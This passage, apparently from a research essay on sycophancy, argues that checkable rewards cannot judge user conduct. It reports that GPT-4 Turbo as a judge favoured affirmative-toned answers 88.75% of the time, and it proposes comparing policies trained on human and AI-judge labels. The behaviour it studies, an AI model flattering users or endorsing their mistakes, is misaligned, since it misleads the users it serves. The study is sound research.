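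Checkable rewards are also unavailable where evaluators' liking for agreement seems to matter most, because no program can check whether a user behaved well. Developers who replace people with an AI judge for such questions need to test whether the judge also favours agreement. GPT-4 Turbo chose answers with an affirmative tone 88.75% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' pairs, but an answer can open cheerfully without endorsing a user's mistake. A direct test would have people and AI judges label the same answers about users' conduct, train one policy on each set of labels, and compare how often each policy sides with a user who was in the wrong.
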